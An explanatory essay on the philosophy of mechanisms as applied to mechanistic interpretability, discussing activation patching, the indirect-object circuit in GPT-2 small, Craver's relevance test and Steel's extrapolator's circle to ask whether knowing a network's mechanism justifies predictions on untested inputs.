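# When two neural network mechanisms count as the same: level of detail, the behavior explained, and prediction on untested inputs

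## Mechanisms, circuits and the argument from tested to untested inputs

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a given behavior of a trained neural network by finding the internal parts that produce it and working out how they interact. Training sets the network's numerical weights automatically, so nobody designs these parts, and researchers have to discover them by experiment, as biologists do with an organism. Philosophers of science have been asking since the 1990s what it takes to explain something by its mechanism, and some of them now apply that work to neural networks.

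Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers often cannot test a model exhaustively because there are too many possible inputs. They argue that knowing how a system's parts work together lets people predict what it will do in untested situations. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone, which ordinary reliability tests gave no reason to expect. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, and anyone who knows about those neurons can predict the mistake.

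### The extrapolation argument

In the CLIP case, knowledge of the parts forecasts a failure. A developer with a product to release usually wants to reason in the other, more reassuring direction:

1. The model behaved well on the tested inputs.
2. Mechanism M produced that behavior.
3. M also operates on the untested inputs.
4. Therefore the model will behave well on the untested inputs.

We can call this the extrapolation argument. Ordinary testing settles the first premise, and experiments on the model's internals bear on the second. The third is harder to make precise. Each input produces a separate run of the network, with its own pattern of internal activity. Saying that M "also operates" on a new input therefore means that the new run contains the same mechanism, and judging this requires a rule for when mechanisms in different runs count as the same.

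A usable rule for when two mechanisms count as the same must be strict enough that M's presence makes good behavior likely, and a developer must be able to apply it without already knowing that the new behavior is good. If "same mechanism" means "same weights", the rule is too loose, because the weights stay fixed between runs and the third premise is therefore true of every input, including those on which the model fails. Requiring exactly the same internal activity is too strict, since it makes the premise false of practically every new input.

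There is some evidence that such rules exist. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict whether a language model's outputs would be correct on tasks that included symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and instruction following. One of their two methods checks whether the key causal variables of a known mechanism are present in the new run, which is close to checking the third premise directly. On inputs unlike those used to build the predictors, their methods did better than predictors based on internal features with no established causal role. This supports a statistical forecast, which is weaker than the argument's unqualified conclusion about what will happen.

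### Mechanism, phenomenon, token and type

Philosophers define mechanisms in many ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that most of them can accept: a mechanism for a phenomenon is a set of parts "whose activities and interactions are organized so as to be responsible for" that phenomenon. The phenomenon is the behavior that the mechanism explains. To specify a neural network's behavior, we need a set of inputs, a way to measure the output, and a contrast between the model's output and an alternative.

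Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, gave an older definition of mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". By "regular" they meant that a mechanism works always, or for the most part, in the same way under the same conditions. The minimal definition drops regularity to allow for mechanisms that work only once. Restoring it would not help the developer's extrapolation argument much, because an untested input is a change of conditions, and someone still has to say whether that change matters.

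The word "mechanism" can also mean either a token or a type. A token mechanism is a single instance, such as what happened inside the model when it processed a particular sentence on a particular occasion. (These tokens are unrelated to the pieces of text, also called tokens, that language models read.) A type is a class under which several tokens count as the same. In biology, for example, the scheme in which DNA yields RNA and RNA yields protein is a type that covers an enormous number of tokens with different sequences and products. Adding more detail to the scheme gives narrower types. The second premise of the extrapolation argument is about tokens that researchers have examined, and the third puts tokens that nobody has examined in the same type.

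### A standard example

Much of the research on sameness of mechanism in language models uses one small task, indirect-object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, performs the task. Researchers still use it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), for example, uses it because the right answer is a single word and the prompts vary in controlled ways.

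The task also shows why the phenomenon must be specified so fully. Wang and colleagues generated their inputs from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Their main output measure was the difference between the model's scores for the two names, and GPT-2 small scored the right name higher 99.3 percent of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7 percent accuracy for the same model. The prompts differ, and the scoring probably does too, since it is easier for the right name to outscore one other name than every other word in the vocabulary. So "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects" can describe several phenomena, and a mechanism for one of them need not be the whole mechanism for another.

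### Looking inside: transformers and activation patching

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. Most later work describes a transformer's parts as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) do in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The network turns each word into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers, each with an attention block and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head reads information at one position in the text and writes it at another. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The MLP block is made of many simple units called neurons and processes each position separately. Every block reads from the residual stream, a running total at each position, and adds its output to it, so later blocks can use the output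 of any earlier one. At the end, the network converts the total into a score, or logit, for each possible next word. A component is any unit that a researcher chooses to treat as one part, such as a head, an MLP block or a single neuron.

To find out which components matter for a behavior, researchers mostly use activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure, which takes three runs:

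1. **Clean run.** The model processes a prompt that produces the behavior, say the sentence above, which leads to "Mary". The researcher saves the activity of its components.
2. **Corrupted run.** The model processes a near-copy that changes the matter of interest. If Mary gives the drink instead of John, the answer should be "John".
3. **Patched run.** The model processes one of the two prompts again, but the researcher overwrites a chosen component's activity with what it was on the other prompt, and measures how far the answer moves.

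Patching a component's clean activity into the corrupted run tests whether the component is enough to restore the behavior, while patching its corrupted activity into the clean run tests whether the behavior needs it. The two tests can give different results. Suppose the behavior depends on a later component C, which works only if A and B both do. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run doesn't restore the behavior, because B is still wrong, but corrupting A alone in the clean run breaks it. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A alone is enough, and corrupting A alone does no damage. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on adapting these techniques for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information was somewhere else, which is a mistake when C needs both A and B.

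Patching relies on the contrast between the original and corrupted prompts, which limits what the experiment can show. If the corrupted prompt changes only the names, patching finds the components that deal with the names and misses those that respond the same way to both prompts. More generally, Heimersheim and Nanda state that a patching result applies only to the set of prompts used to obtain it and doesn't show how the model behaves on others. So the experiments that support the second premise do not settle the third.

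An interchange intervention is the same operation used to test a hypothesis about the network's computation. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines it using two inputs, a base and a source. The network processes the base, but chosen parts are set to the values they would have had on the source. Beforehand, the researcher writes down a simple account of the computation with named intermediate quantities, assigns each quantity to some part of the network, and works out what output the account predicts after each swap. A perfect account predicts the network's output correctly for every pair of inputs. Real accounts fall short, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) measures how well they fit by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of predictions that are correct.

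Wang and colleagues ran similar swaps on four heads that detect the repeated name ("John", in the example), to find out whether those heads tell the next heads in the chain which name is repeated or where in the sentence it first appeared. Swapping in activity from sentences with a different position reduced the score difference by at least 88 percent as much as disrupting the next heads did. Activity from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8 percent of the effect, so the heads pass on the name's position.

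### Circuits, faithfulness and overlap

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections proposed as the mechanism for a behavior. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define it operationally as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. They accept that different methods will find different sets.

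Wang and colleagues propose a circuit of 26 attention heads for identifying indirect objects. Its main classes of heads correspond to three steps: find the names that occur earlier in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. To test the proposal, they ablated everything outside the circuit, which means they replaced each component's activity with another value. They used the component's average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The choice of value affects the result.

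Faithfulness is how closely the circuit, with the rest ablated, reproduces the full model's behavior. The full model's average score difference between the two names was 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, or 87 percent of the model's performance. That is a good score, but the tests covered only attention heads and left every MLP block running. The model could not do the task at all once Wang and colleagues knocked out all the MLP blocks after the first layer, so the 26 heads are the mechanism only if much of the rest of the model keeps working. Some heads also contribute only when others fail. When the team disabled all the heads that normally copy the answer to the output, the score difference dropped by just 5 percent because these backup heads took over.

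Researchers often measure the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of parts the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If one circuit consists of heads a, b, c and d and the other of c, d and e, they share two heads out of five, so the index is 0.4. The index ranges from 0 for circuits with no parts in common to 1 for identical circuits.

Overlap is easy to compute, but it should be used carefully as a measure of sameness, because two circuits can share nearly all their listed components while only one of them performs the task. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), an automated search method produced a circuit for the indirect-object task that contained at least 90 percent of the components in the hand-found circuit but had a faithfulness of 0 percent. The 90 percent figure counts only how much of the hand-found circuit reappears,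 so it is more generous than the Jaccard index, and it ignores connections.

### Two worries about the third premise

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small on sentences outside their original set. The circuit distinguishes the two names by detecting which one occurs twice, so they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle to make both names repeat. The model then ranked the wrong name higher 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the inserted sentence was about John, whose name was already repeated, the error rate was 0.4 percent, so the added length did not cause the errors.

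One could say that the same mechanism operates on the sentences with two Marys, because the network still detects repeated names and suppresses them, and now has two to suppress. Then the third premise is true and the conclusion is false, at least for about a quarter of the sentences. One could also say that the mechanism doesn't operate, because it was supposed to output the one remaining name and no name remains. Wang and colleagues do not claim to know what happens inside the model here, but they did see some of the suppressing heads attending to the second "Mary", a pattern that their original sentences could not have shown.

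The "no" answer saves the argument but may make it circular, because the behavior helps to define the mechanism. Machamer and colleagues individuate mechanisms partly by their finish conditions and functional roles, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that the search for a mechanism typically begins with a phenomenon to explain. If producing the right name is part of what makes something mechanism M, then a developer has to know that the model gets the new sentences right before asserting that M operates on them, and the third premise assumes the conclusion.

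The other worry is that descriptions of mechanisms are arbitrary, because they change with the grain, or level of detail, that investigators choose. The indirect-object circuit includes 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, or 18 percent. If each head is counted separately at each position in the text, the same circuit is 1.1 percent of the total. Heimersheim and Nanda list options ranging from the whole residual stream at one layer to single neurons. Williams and colleagues deny that a network has one true decomposition, and say the best choice depends on what the researcher wants to do.

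According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether two mechanisms are of the same type depends on which type we care about, but once we settle that, there seems to be a fact of the matter. The answer can therefore depend on who chooses the type and when. A developer who wants to defend the third premise can describe M more and more coarsely until the description covers the new runs, and a critic can keep adding detail until it no longer covers them.

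## How the behavior to be explained decides what is in the mechanism

When a developer says that mechanism M produced the model's good behavior, their choice of which behavior to explain settles much of what M contains. The philosopher Stuart Glennan wrote in 1996 that nobody can identify a mechanism without saying what it does. Philosophers now call this Glennan's Law, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to the biologist Stuart Kauffman in 1971. Every mechanism is a mechanism for some phenomenon, and a part belongs to the mechanism only if it is relevant to that phenomenon.

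A mechanism is therefore different from the object it is found in. Kaiser, in *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, gives the example of a muscle fiber. The fiber's membrane looks like a natural boundary, but the mechanism for contraction includes neurotransmitters outside it. The mechanism also excludes many things inside the membrane, because the fiber does more than contract. Similarly, GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads whatever behavior is being explained, but a head that matters for identifying indirect objects may have no role in closing quotation marks.

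Investigators can't invent the phenomenon they explain, and they often revise their description of it as they learn about its parts. Suppose a researcher wants to explain how GPT-2 small names the recipient of a gift. After finding the heads that detect repeated names, the researcher might decide that the model picks the name that occurs only once. The new description would exclude sentences in which both names repeat, which the old one included.

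### Craver's test for relevance

Glennan's Law is not much use without an account of relevance. Philosophers want a rule that admits the parts that do the work and excludes those that merely change at the same time. The best-known rule is mutual manipulability, which Carl Craver proposed in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote his fullest statement of it. In outline, an investigator does three things:

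1. Check that the candidate is a part of the system.
2. Change the part's activity, by stimulating or inhibiting it, and see whether the phenomenon changes. This is the bottom-up experiment.
3. Change the phenomenon and see whether the part's activity changes. This is the top-down experiment.

A part is constitutively relevant, meaning that its activity helps to make up the phenomenon, if both experiments produce a change, and irrelevant if neither does. Craver's statement doesn't cover the case where only one does, but he treats one failed experiment as enough to exclude blood flow in the brain from the mechanism for a mental task. Blood flow changes when someone performs the task, so it passes the top-down experiment, but preventing the increase in blood flow does not stop the person from performing the task.

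Interpretability researchers run both kinds of experiment, usually without using Craver's terms. Ablating a head is a bottom-up experiment, and comparing its activity on two prompts is a top-down one. Activation patching combines them, because patching a head can change the output only if the head responded differently to the two prompts and that difference affects later computation.

### The objection that nobody can manipulate a whole by itself

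Craver wanted the manipulations to be ideal interventions, a notion he took from James Woodward's theory of causation. An ideal intervention tests whether X affects Y by changing X in a way that can affect Y only through X. A drug trial fails this standard if the patients who get the drug also get better nursing, because the nursing could also help them recover.

The top-down experiment can't meet the standard either. A phenomenon depends on what its parts do, so it can't change unless at least one part changes too. Anything that changes the phenomenon must therefore also change some part directly, rather than through the phenomenon. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that ideal interventions on phenomena are impossible. Craver's rule then either leads to absurdity or has no content, depending on how one reads it.

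In a blog post, *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, Piccinini replies to an earlier version of this objection. He says that scientists perform mutual manipulations all the time, so something must be wrong with the objection. On his account, a top-down experiment changes the input to the whole system, and the effect spreads through the parts until it reaches the one of interest. He adds that Craver had defined a special notion of ideal intervention to suit parts and wholes. In the comments, the philosopher Beate Krickel doubts that this is enough. If the definition is relaxed so that an intervention may change a whole and its part together, the experimenter must already know that the part belongs to the whole, which is what the test was supposed to find out.

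Piccinini's reading is the natural one for someone studying a network. Researchers change the prompt, which is an ordinary cause of everything the heads do afterwards. Nobody intervenes on "identifying the indirect object" itself.

### Two repairs

In 2021 Craver, Glennan and Mark Povich proposed a repair along similar lines. They redefined a phenomenon as a relation between an input and an output, and counted a part as relevant if it lies causally between the two. They also described a set of experiments that together show this:

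- Blocking the part while the input is present changes or prevents the output.
- Stimulating the part produces the output.
- Presenting the input produces the output, and the part becomes active as well.

The part's activity must be of the same kind, and within an overlapping range, in all the experiments.

This suits networks, which have clear inputs and outputs, but Baumgartner and Casini find several problems with it. One is that a part that passes the experiments belongs to the mechanism, but a part that fails them may belong too. Craver and his coauthors accept this because of cases like the kidneys. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood by itself, so removing one makes no difference, yet both are relevant. The backup heads in GPT-2 small raise the same problem. Drawing a circuit's boundary also requires ruling heads out, which this kind of test can't do.

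Baumgartner and Casini also construct a case in which a part passes every experiment without ever carrying influence from input to output. Under some background conditions, the input affects the part but the part doesn't affect the output. Under others, the part affects the output but the input doesn't affect the part. An experimenter who tests the two effects under different conditions will find both and wrongly conclude that the part carries influence from input to output. Activation patching avoids this mistake if the two prompts share the same background. Either the part's activity is the same on both prompts, so overwriting it changes nothing, or it differs but the difference doesn't affect the output. A researcher who ablates heads on one set of prompts and records their activity on another can still make the mistake.

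Researchers also disagree about whether a mechanism includes standing conditions, which must be in place for the phenomenon to occur but do not respond to the input. A bicycle's bottom bracket, for example, holds the pedals' spindle in the frame. The bicycle needs it to move, but pedaling does not change it. Craver and his coauthors count the bracket as part of the mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini answer that it isn't causally between pedaling and moving, and that if it counts anyway, it is hard to see why gravity and moderate temperatures should not. Networks can also have components that behave the same way on every prompt in the set but without which the output would collapse. Some of the MLP blocks that Wang and colleagues left running may be like this. Ablating such components will reveal them, but patching between similar prompts will miss them, so researchers who use different methods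 may be taking different sides in this dispute without knowing it.

Baumgartner and Casini prefer their own repair, the No De-Coupling theory, which turns the original objection into a definition. Since nobody can change a phenomenon without changing its parts, they use that fact to identify the parts that matter. A part is a constituent if it belongs to a set that meets four conditions:

- **Parthood:** the members of the set are parts of the phenomenon in space and time.
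- **Coupling:** every cause of the phenomenon under study also causes a change in at least one member of the set.
- **Minimality:** no member is redundant, so removing any of them would break the coupling.
- **No de-coupling:** the coupling survives however many further causes investigators bring in.

Both kidneys qualify because each belongs to some set of this kind, but the bicycle bracket does not qualify. Piccinini objects to the idea that a cause reaches the part and the whole along separate paths. He says that when he pushes a shopping cart, the same push moves the groceries in it. Baumgartner and Casini maintain that the paths are different because the part and the phenomenon are different things.

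Even if they are right about that, the last condition is hard for the developer to establish, because it covers all possible causes of the phenomenon and investigators can try only some of them. Baumgartner and Casini accept that one can establish it only by induction, after repeated failures to break the coupling. So on their theory, the claim that a head belongs to M already relies on an inference from tested cases to untested ones.

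### Which parts, and how large

All of these tests begin after someone has divided the system into candidate parts. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that the "new mechanists", as philosophers call Craver, Glennan and their allies, have not said how to do this. Her example is a neuron that releases neurotransmitters when other neurotransmitters reach it. The textbook explanation describes receptors, ion channels and membranes. She sets three bad explanations beside it:

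- One cites a vibration of the membrane that always follows exposure but has no effect on the release.
- Another cuts the neuron into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next.
- The last describes the whole process atom by atom.

The vibration is only a correlate, so an adequate account of causation would exclude it. The other two explanations are harder to dismiss, because everything in them is true and causal. Few people would accept the quarter-neurons as an explanation, but they pass Craver's test because changing a quarter changes what the neuron releases, and exposing the neuron to neurotransmitters changes what each quarter does.

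Franklin-Hall tries several other criteria for good parts and finds that they don't help. Scientists can detect the properties of a quarter-neuron with several independent instruments, just as they can those of an ion channel. If good parts need only some stable properties, quarter-neurons have them, and if good parts are the most stable ones available, every explanation has to be given in terms of fundamental physics. Accepting whatever parts scientists use would report their practice without explaining what is good about it.

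She makes a similar complaint about levels. Many mechanists recommend explaining a phenomenon by the parts one level below it, and define that level as the mechanism's immediate components. This definition is empty until someone says what a genuine component is. And if taking a system apart improves an explanation, mechanists also need to explain why they stop after one step.

We can easily construct the equivalent of a quarter-neuron in GPT-2 small by dividing its 12 layers into four blocks of three. Corrupting the output of any block can change the model's answer, and changing the prompt changes the activity in every block. The four-block description is true and causal, but it applies to every prompt the model could receive, including those on which the model fails. It therefore doesn't help the extrapolation argument any more than saying that the weights are the same does.

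A system's own structure may help determine where a mechanism's boundaries lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Herbert Simon's proposal to identify parts as clusters whose members interact more strongly with each other than with anything outside the cluster. Simon expected evolved systems to contain such clusters, since damage to one need not disable the rest of the system. Kaiser replies that someone has to choose a threshold for "more strongly", and that interaction strength doesn't separate working parts from background conditions. In transformers, all blocks communicate through the residual stream, so the architecture does not guarantee clusters larger than a block. Training might still produce them, but researchers would have to show that it had.

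### Where convention enters, and how far facts can replace it

Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, accepts that human choices play a part in identifying mechanisms. He was examining the view that natural categories are clusters of properties held together by mechanisms, and he doubted that mechanisms are objective enough to settle disputes about categories. He argues that convention enters, partly but unavoidably, in three decisions. Each has a counterpart in networks:

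- **Which mechanisms define kinds.** Suppose two tasks rely on the same heads to detect repeated names but on different heads to write the answer. Whether they are one kind of behavior or two depends on which of these mechanisms we classify by.
- **When two mechanisms are of the same type.** If a backup head takes over from a disabled one, the new run may go through the same steps using different parts.
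- **Where one mechanism ends and another begins.** The mechanism for identifying indirect objects could start with the heads that detect repetition, or with the earlier layers that supply those heads with information.

Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that legitimate categories have to respect the causal structure of things. People can describe that structure more or less abstractly, according to their needs, but they can't invent it.

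Kaiser sets out a stronger reply for realists, who think mechanisms have real boundaries. They can say that scientists' interests determine which phenomenon they study, but once scientists have specified it fully enough, their interests no longer affect what is relevant to it. She attributes this position to Glennan and thinks Craver is also committed to it. William Bechtel thinks instead that mechanisms with definite boundaries do not exist in nature, and that scientists impose both the boundaries and the time scale. Kaiser thinks a realist could answer that mechanisms would then not exist at all, since nothing would determine which parts belonged to which mechanism.

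The realist reply works fairly well for the question of where a mechanism ends. If two researchers agree on the prompts, the contrast, the output measure and the division into heads, they can measure how much a given head affects the output. They still have to decide how large an effect must be for the head to count as part of the circuit.

This reply helps less in deciding whether two mechanisms are of the same type. Kaiser states it for tokens, saying that each particular phenomenon has its own particular mechanism, with a real boundary. But the third premise of the extrapolation argument is about types, and a developer could not tell which differences between tokens to ignore, even with complete knowledge of each one. The developer has to specify the type as well as the phenomenon, and the reply takes the division into parts for granted, so Franklin-Hall's complaint remains.

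### Specifying a phenomenon for a network

Changing the prompt set, the contrast prompt or the output measure changes the phenomenon being explained, and it can change which of the network's components are relevant.

Most simply, the choice of prompts can change which components appear to be part of the mechanism. If the right answer is always the second name to appear, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", a component that always copies the second name would help on every prompt and look like an important part of the mechanism. If we added an equal number of prompts in which the right answer is the first name, the same component would help on half the prompts and hurt on the other half, so its average effect could be close to zero.

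The output measure has a less obvious effect. Let *m* be the network's logit for "Mary" and *j* its logit for "John". Wang and colleagues' main measure was the difference between them:

*d* = *m* − *j*

To get the probability of "Mary", the network exponentiates every logit and divides the result for "Mary" by the total. If *R* is the sum for all the other words in the vocabulary, then:

P(Mary) = e^*m* / (e^*m* + e^*j* + *R*)

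A hypothetical component N detects when a sentence needs a person's name and adds the same amount, *c*, to the logits of both names. The difference between the two logits stays the same, because (*m* + *c*) − (*j* + *c*) = *m* − *j*. But the probability of "Mary" rises, because both names' logits increase relative to those of the rest of the vocabulary.

The effect can be large. Suppose that without N the exponentiated logits are 20 for "Mary", 1 for "John" and 79 for everything else combined. The probability of "Mary" is then 20 percent, and the logit difference between the two names is about 3. If N adds 2 to both names' logits, it multiplies their exponentiated logits by about 7.4. The probability of "Mary" rises to 63 percent, while the logit difference stays the same.

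A researcher who uses the score difference will therefore leave N out of the mechanism, and one who uses the probability has reason to include it. Neither is mistaken, because N affects whether the network produces "Mary" at all but not the difference between its scores for "Mary" and "John". The realist reply handles this sort of case well, since both of these are facts about the network.

Switching to probability is not enough to reveal N if the corrupted prompt only changes who gives the drink. That prompt still calls for a name, so patching N changes nothing under either measure. To detect N, the researcher needs either a contrast prompt that calls for another kind of word, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John wanted to", or an ablation that disrupts N. The averages that Wang and colleagues used for ablation would hardly have disturbed N, because they came from sentences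 that also call for a name. Their measure and ablation method are both suited to studying how the model chooses between names rather than why it produces a name.

Suppose researchers identify M using the score difference, and M also operates on a new prompt. A developer has some reason to expect the model to rank "Mary" above "John" on that prompt. But if N fails there, the model may output "the" or "them" instead. A developer who wants to predict the actual output needs to explain a broader phenomenon, which will usually have a larger mechanism with more parts to check on each new input.

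### What this means for taking networks apart

Williams and colleagues draw two lessons for interpretability from the philosophy of mechanisms. The first is that researchers should stop treating the study of behavior as a rival to the study of internals. They recommend experiments that map unexpected behavior in edge cases and patterns in how a model breaks down, because researchers can use the results to decide what to look for inside the model. The sentences with two Marys are one such edge case.

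The other lesson is that a network may not have one correct set of parts. Many researchers now use sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activity as a combination of simpler elements called features. Depending on the experimenter's choices, a sparse autoencoder produces fewer, broader features or more numerous, narrower ones. Researchers often regard this "feature splitting" as a defect because they assume that one correct set of features exists. Williams and colleagues question that assumption. They point out that in biology, a neuron's firing can be a single step in one mechanism and also have a mechanism of its own, made of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other. They propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

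This is only a partial answer to Franklin-Hall, who asked what makes some parts explanatory, because people can disagree about which decomposition gives the most understanding. It is more helpful when the aim is prediction, because researchers can check predictions against results. Describing GPT-2 small as a set of heads that suppress repeated names gives them a reason to expect trouble from a second "Mary", while dividing it into four blocks does not. But that prediction is about the choice between two names. The same set of heads could leave out N, and researchers then couldn't use it to predict that the model would fail to produce a name on some prompt.

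## Whether defining a mechanism by its behavior makes the prediction circular

If every mechanism is a mechanism for some behavior, as Glennan's Law states, the extrapolation argument may be circular. This worry conflates two problems. The definitional problem is that good behavior may be part of what the developer means by "mechanism M". The epistemic problem, which can remain even with a better definition, is that the developer may be able to learn that M operates on the new inputs only by learning how the model behaves on them.

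### A network that nearly doubles

A small invented network has both problems. Its job is to double whole numbers. Part P multiplies the input by 2. Part Q outputs 1 if the input is above 1,000 and 0 otherwise, and the network adds the two results:

*f*(*x*) = 2*x* + *Q*(*x*)

Two ordinary neurons are enough to build Q. One computes *x* − 1,000 and the other *x* − 1,001, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. Q is the first neuron's output minus the second's. On 7, Q is 0 and the network outputs 14. On 1,500, Q is 500 − 499 = 1, so the network outputs 3,001.

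Suppose the developer tests only numbers below 1,000 and every answer is right. Setting Q's output to 0 changes none of the answers, and changing the input from 7 to 700 doesn't change Q's output. Q therefore fails both of Craver's experiments, and the developer draws a boundary that contains only P. When the input is 1,500, P does exactly what it did at 7, so the third premise of the extrapolation argument is true. But the developer predicts an output of 3,000, which is wrong.

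In hindsight, the boundary should have included Q, but no test below 1,000 gives a reason to include it. Anyone who knew that Q matters above 1,000 would already know that the network stops doubling there.

### Getting the behavior out of the definition

The developer could define M as whatever makes the network double its input, on every input. The argument is then valid, because by definition the network doubles its input wherever M operates. But nobody can know that M operates on the input 1,500 without already knowing that the output is 3,000.

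M could also be defined as whatever makes the network double the numbers in the test set. P fits this definition, and the developer can check that P runs at 1,500 without knowing the right answer, so the prediction isn't circular. But the definition doesn't cover 1,500. P and Q together also double every number below 1,000, so the tests can't determine whether M is P alone or P and Q together.

It works better to use the behavior to find the part, then define the part by what it does inside the network. After finding P by studying small numbers, the developer defines M as the part that multiplies its input by 2 and adds the result to the output. Whether that happens at 1,500 is a fact about the network's internals and doesn't depend on whether the output is correct.

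This removes the definitional circle, but it also shows that the extrapolation argument omitted the premise that nothing outside M changes the output on the new inputs. In the doubling network, that premise is false. The developer can discover this without being given the correct output, by running 1,500 through the whole network and then again with everything except P ablated. The whole network outputs 3,001 and P alone outputs 3,000, so something other than P is contributing. This is the faithfulness test used in the study of circuits.

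If the two results had agreed, the developer would have learned that P accounts for the output, but not whether the output is right. Suppose a network consists of P alone, and its task is to double numbers up to 1,000 and to double and add 1 for numbers above that. At 1,500, P fully explains why the network outputs 3,000, but the correct answer is 3,001. The sentences with two Marys may be a similar case, if GPT-2 small handles them by suppressing repeated names as usual. No definition of "mechanism" can prevent such errors, because they come from a mismatch between the network and the task.

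### Steel's extrapolator's circle

Other sciences face the same epistemic problem. In his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel asks how scientists can carry a causal finding from a population they have studied, such as rats, to a target population they can't study directly, such as humans. Trott reviews the book and quotes its main passages in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. To justify the extrapolation, scientists need to learn that the two populations are alike in the ways that matter "without already knowing the causal relationship in the target". Steel calls this challenge the extrapolator's circle.

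Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives a schematic example. Suppose X causes Y through Z in the study population. To show that the same mechanism exists in the target population, researchers might check that X affects Z there and that Z affects Y. But then they already know that X causes Y in the target, and they no longer need the original study.

Steel answers with a method he calls comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the population they can study, then compare it with the target only at stages where a difference is likely and would matter. They prefer late stages, because a difference earlier in the chain should show up there.

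His main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by mold, which cause liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to them also had more liver cancer, but many of those people had hepatitis B, which can cause liver cancer by itself. Nobody could ethically run the decisive experiment, so researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The poison also bound to DNA in rat liver cells and produced a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that rats were a better guide to humans than mice were, without having traced the whole process in humans. Trott reasonably questions one further comparison, which found more of this DNA damage in human cells than in rat cells.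 The human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living rats, so the setting might explain part of the difference.

Khosrowi explains the logic of comparing late stages. If the poison can influence cancer only through some stage E, then E is a bottleneck. If changes in exposure still produce changes at E in the target, differences further upstream can't have blocked the effect, so researchers don't need to examine them.

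In the doubling network, Q's contribution goes around P's output, so P's output is not a bottleneck. The only bottleneck is the final sum. To compare the networks there, the developer would have to decide whether a doubling network should produce 3,001. Transformers have a similar layout, since the residual stream usually lets influence bypass any particular head.

Steel's method is also meant for a weaker kind of conclusion, that one thing is causally relevant to another. That conclusion is true at 1,500, since raising the input to 1,501 raises the output by 2, just as raising it from 7 to 8 does. The causal relationship carries over, but the developer still gets the wrong number.

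### Predicting what has not happened yet

Khosrowi's main criticism is that policymakers usually need a different kind of extrapolation from the one in the aflatoxin case. In that case, people had already eaten the poison and some had already developed cancer, and the question was whether the poison had caused the cancer. He calls this attributive extrapolation. Policymakers usually need predictive extrapolation, where neither the intervention nor its effect has occurred in the target.

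Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region because people hung them properly, and a government wants to know whether nets will work in another region, where people might use them for fishing. If nobody there has ever had a net, the number of properly hung nets is zero for everyone, so survey data can't show whether distribution leads to proper use or whether proper use reduces malaria. Handing out nets there would answer the question, but then there would be no need to extrapolate. Khosrowi argues that Steel's method can't work for new interventions if researchers rely only on the statistical data that economists prefer, though he does not reject the method in general. He also notes that Julian Reiss, in 2010, questioned whether even the aflatoxin researchers had avoided the circularity.

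A developer is better placed than the government to observe the target, because feeding 1,500 into a network costs almost nothing and harms nobody. But the developer may not have the target input, since nobody knows before release everything that users will type. Even with the input, it can be expensive to find out whether the model's answer to a hard legal or medical question is right.

Khosrowi suggests testing pieces of the mechanism separately, such as whether the insecticide kills mosquitoes from the new region, and asking local people what they would do with a net. A network can't be relied on to report what it would do, but testing its pieces separately works well. The developer can run Q by itself on every number up to a million and see it switch on at 1,001. This is easy once someone has identified Q as a part worth testing, but a language model has millions or billions of weights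 and no list of parts.

### Asking whether trusted cases explain a new one

Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, proposed settling on an explanation using cases that people trust and then asking whether it also covers a new case. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides this plan into three problems: defining precisely what an explanation is, finding specific enough explanations of important behaviors, and checking whether a particular instance of a behavior happened because of a given explanation. The third problem is close to the developer's third premise.

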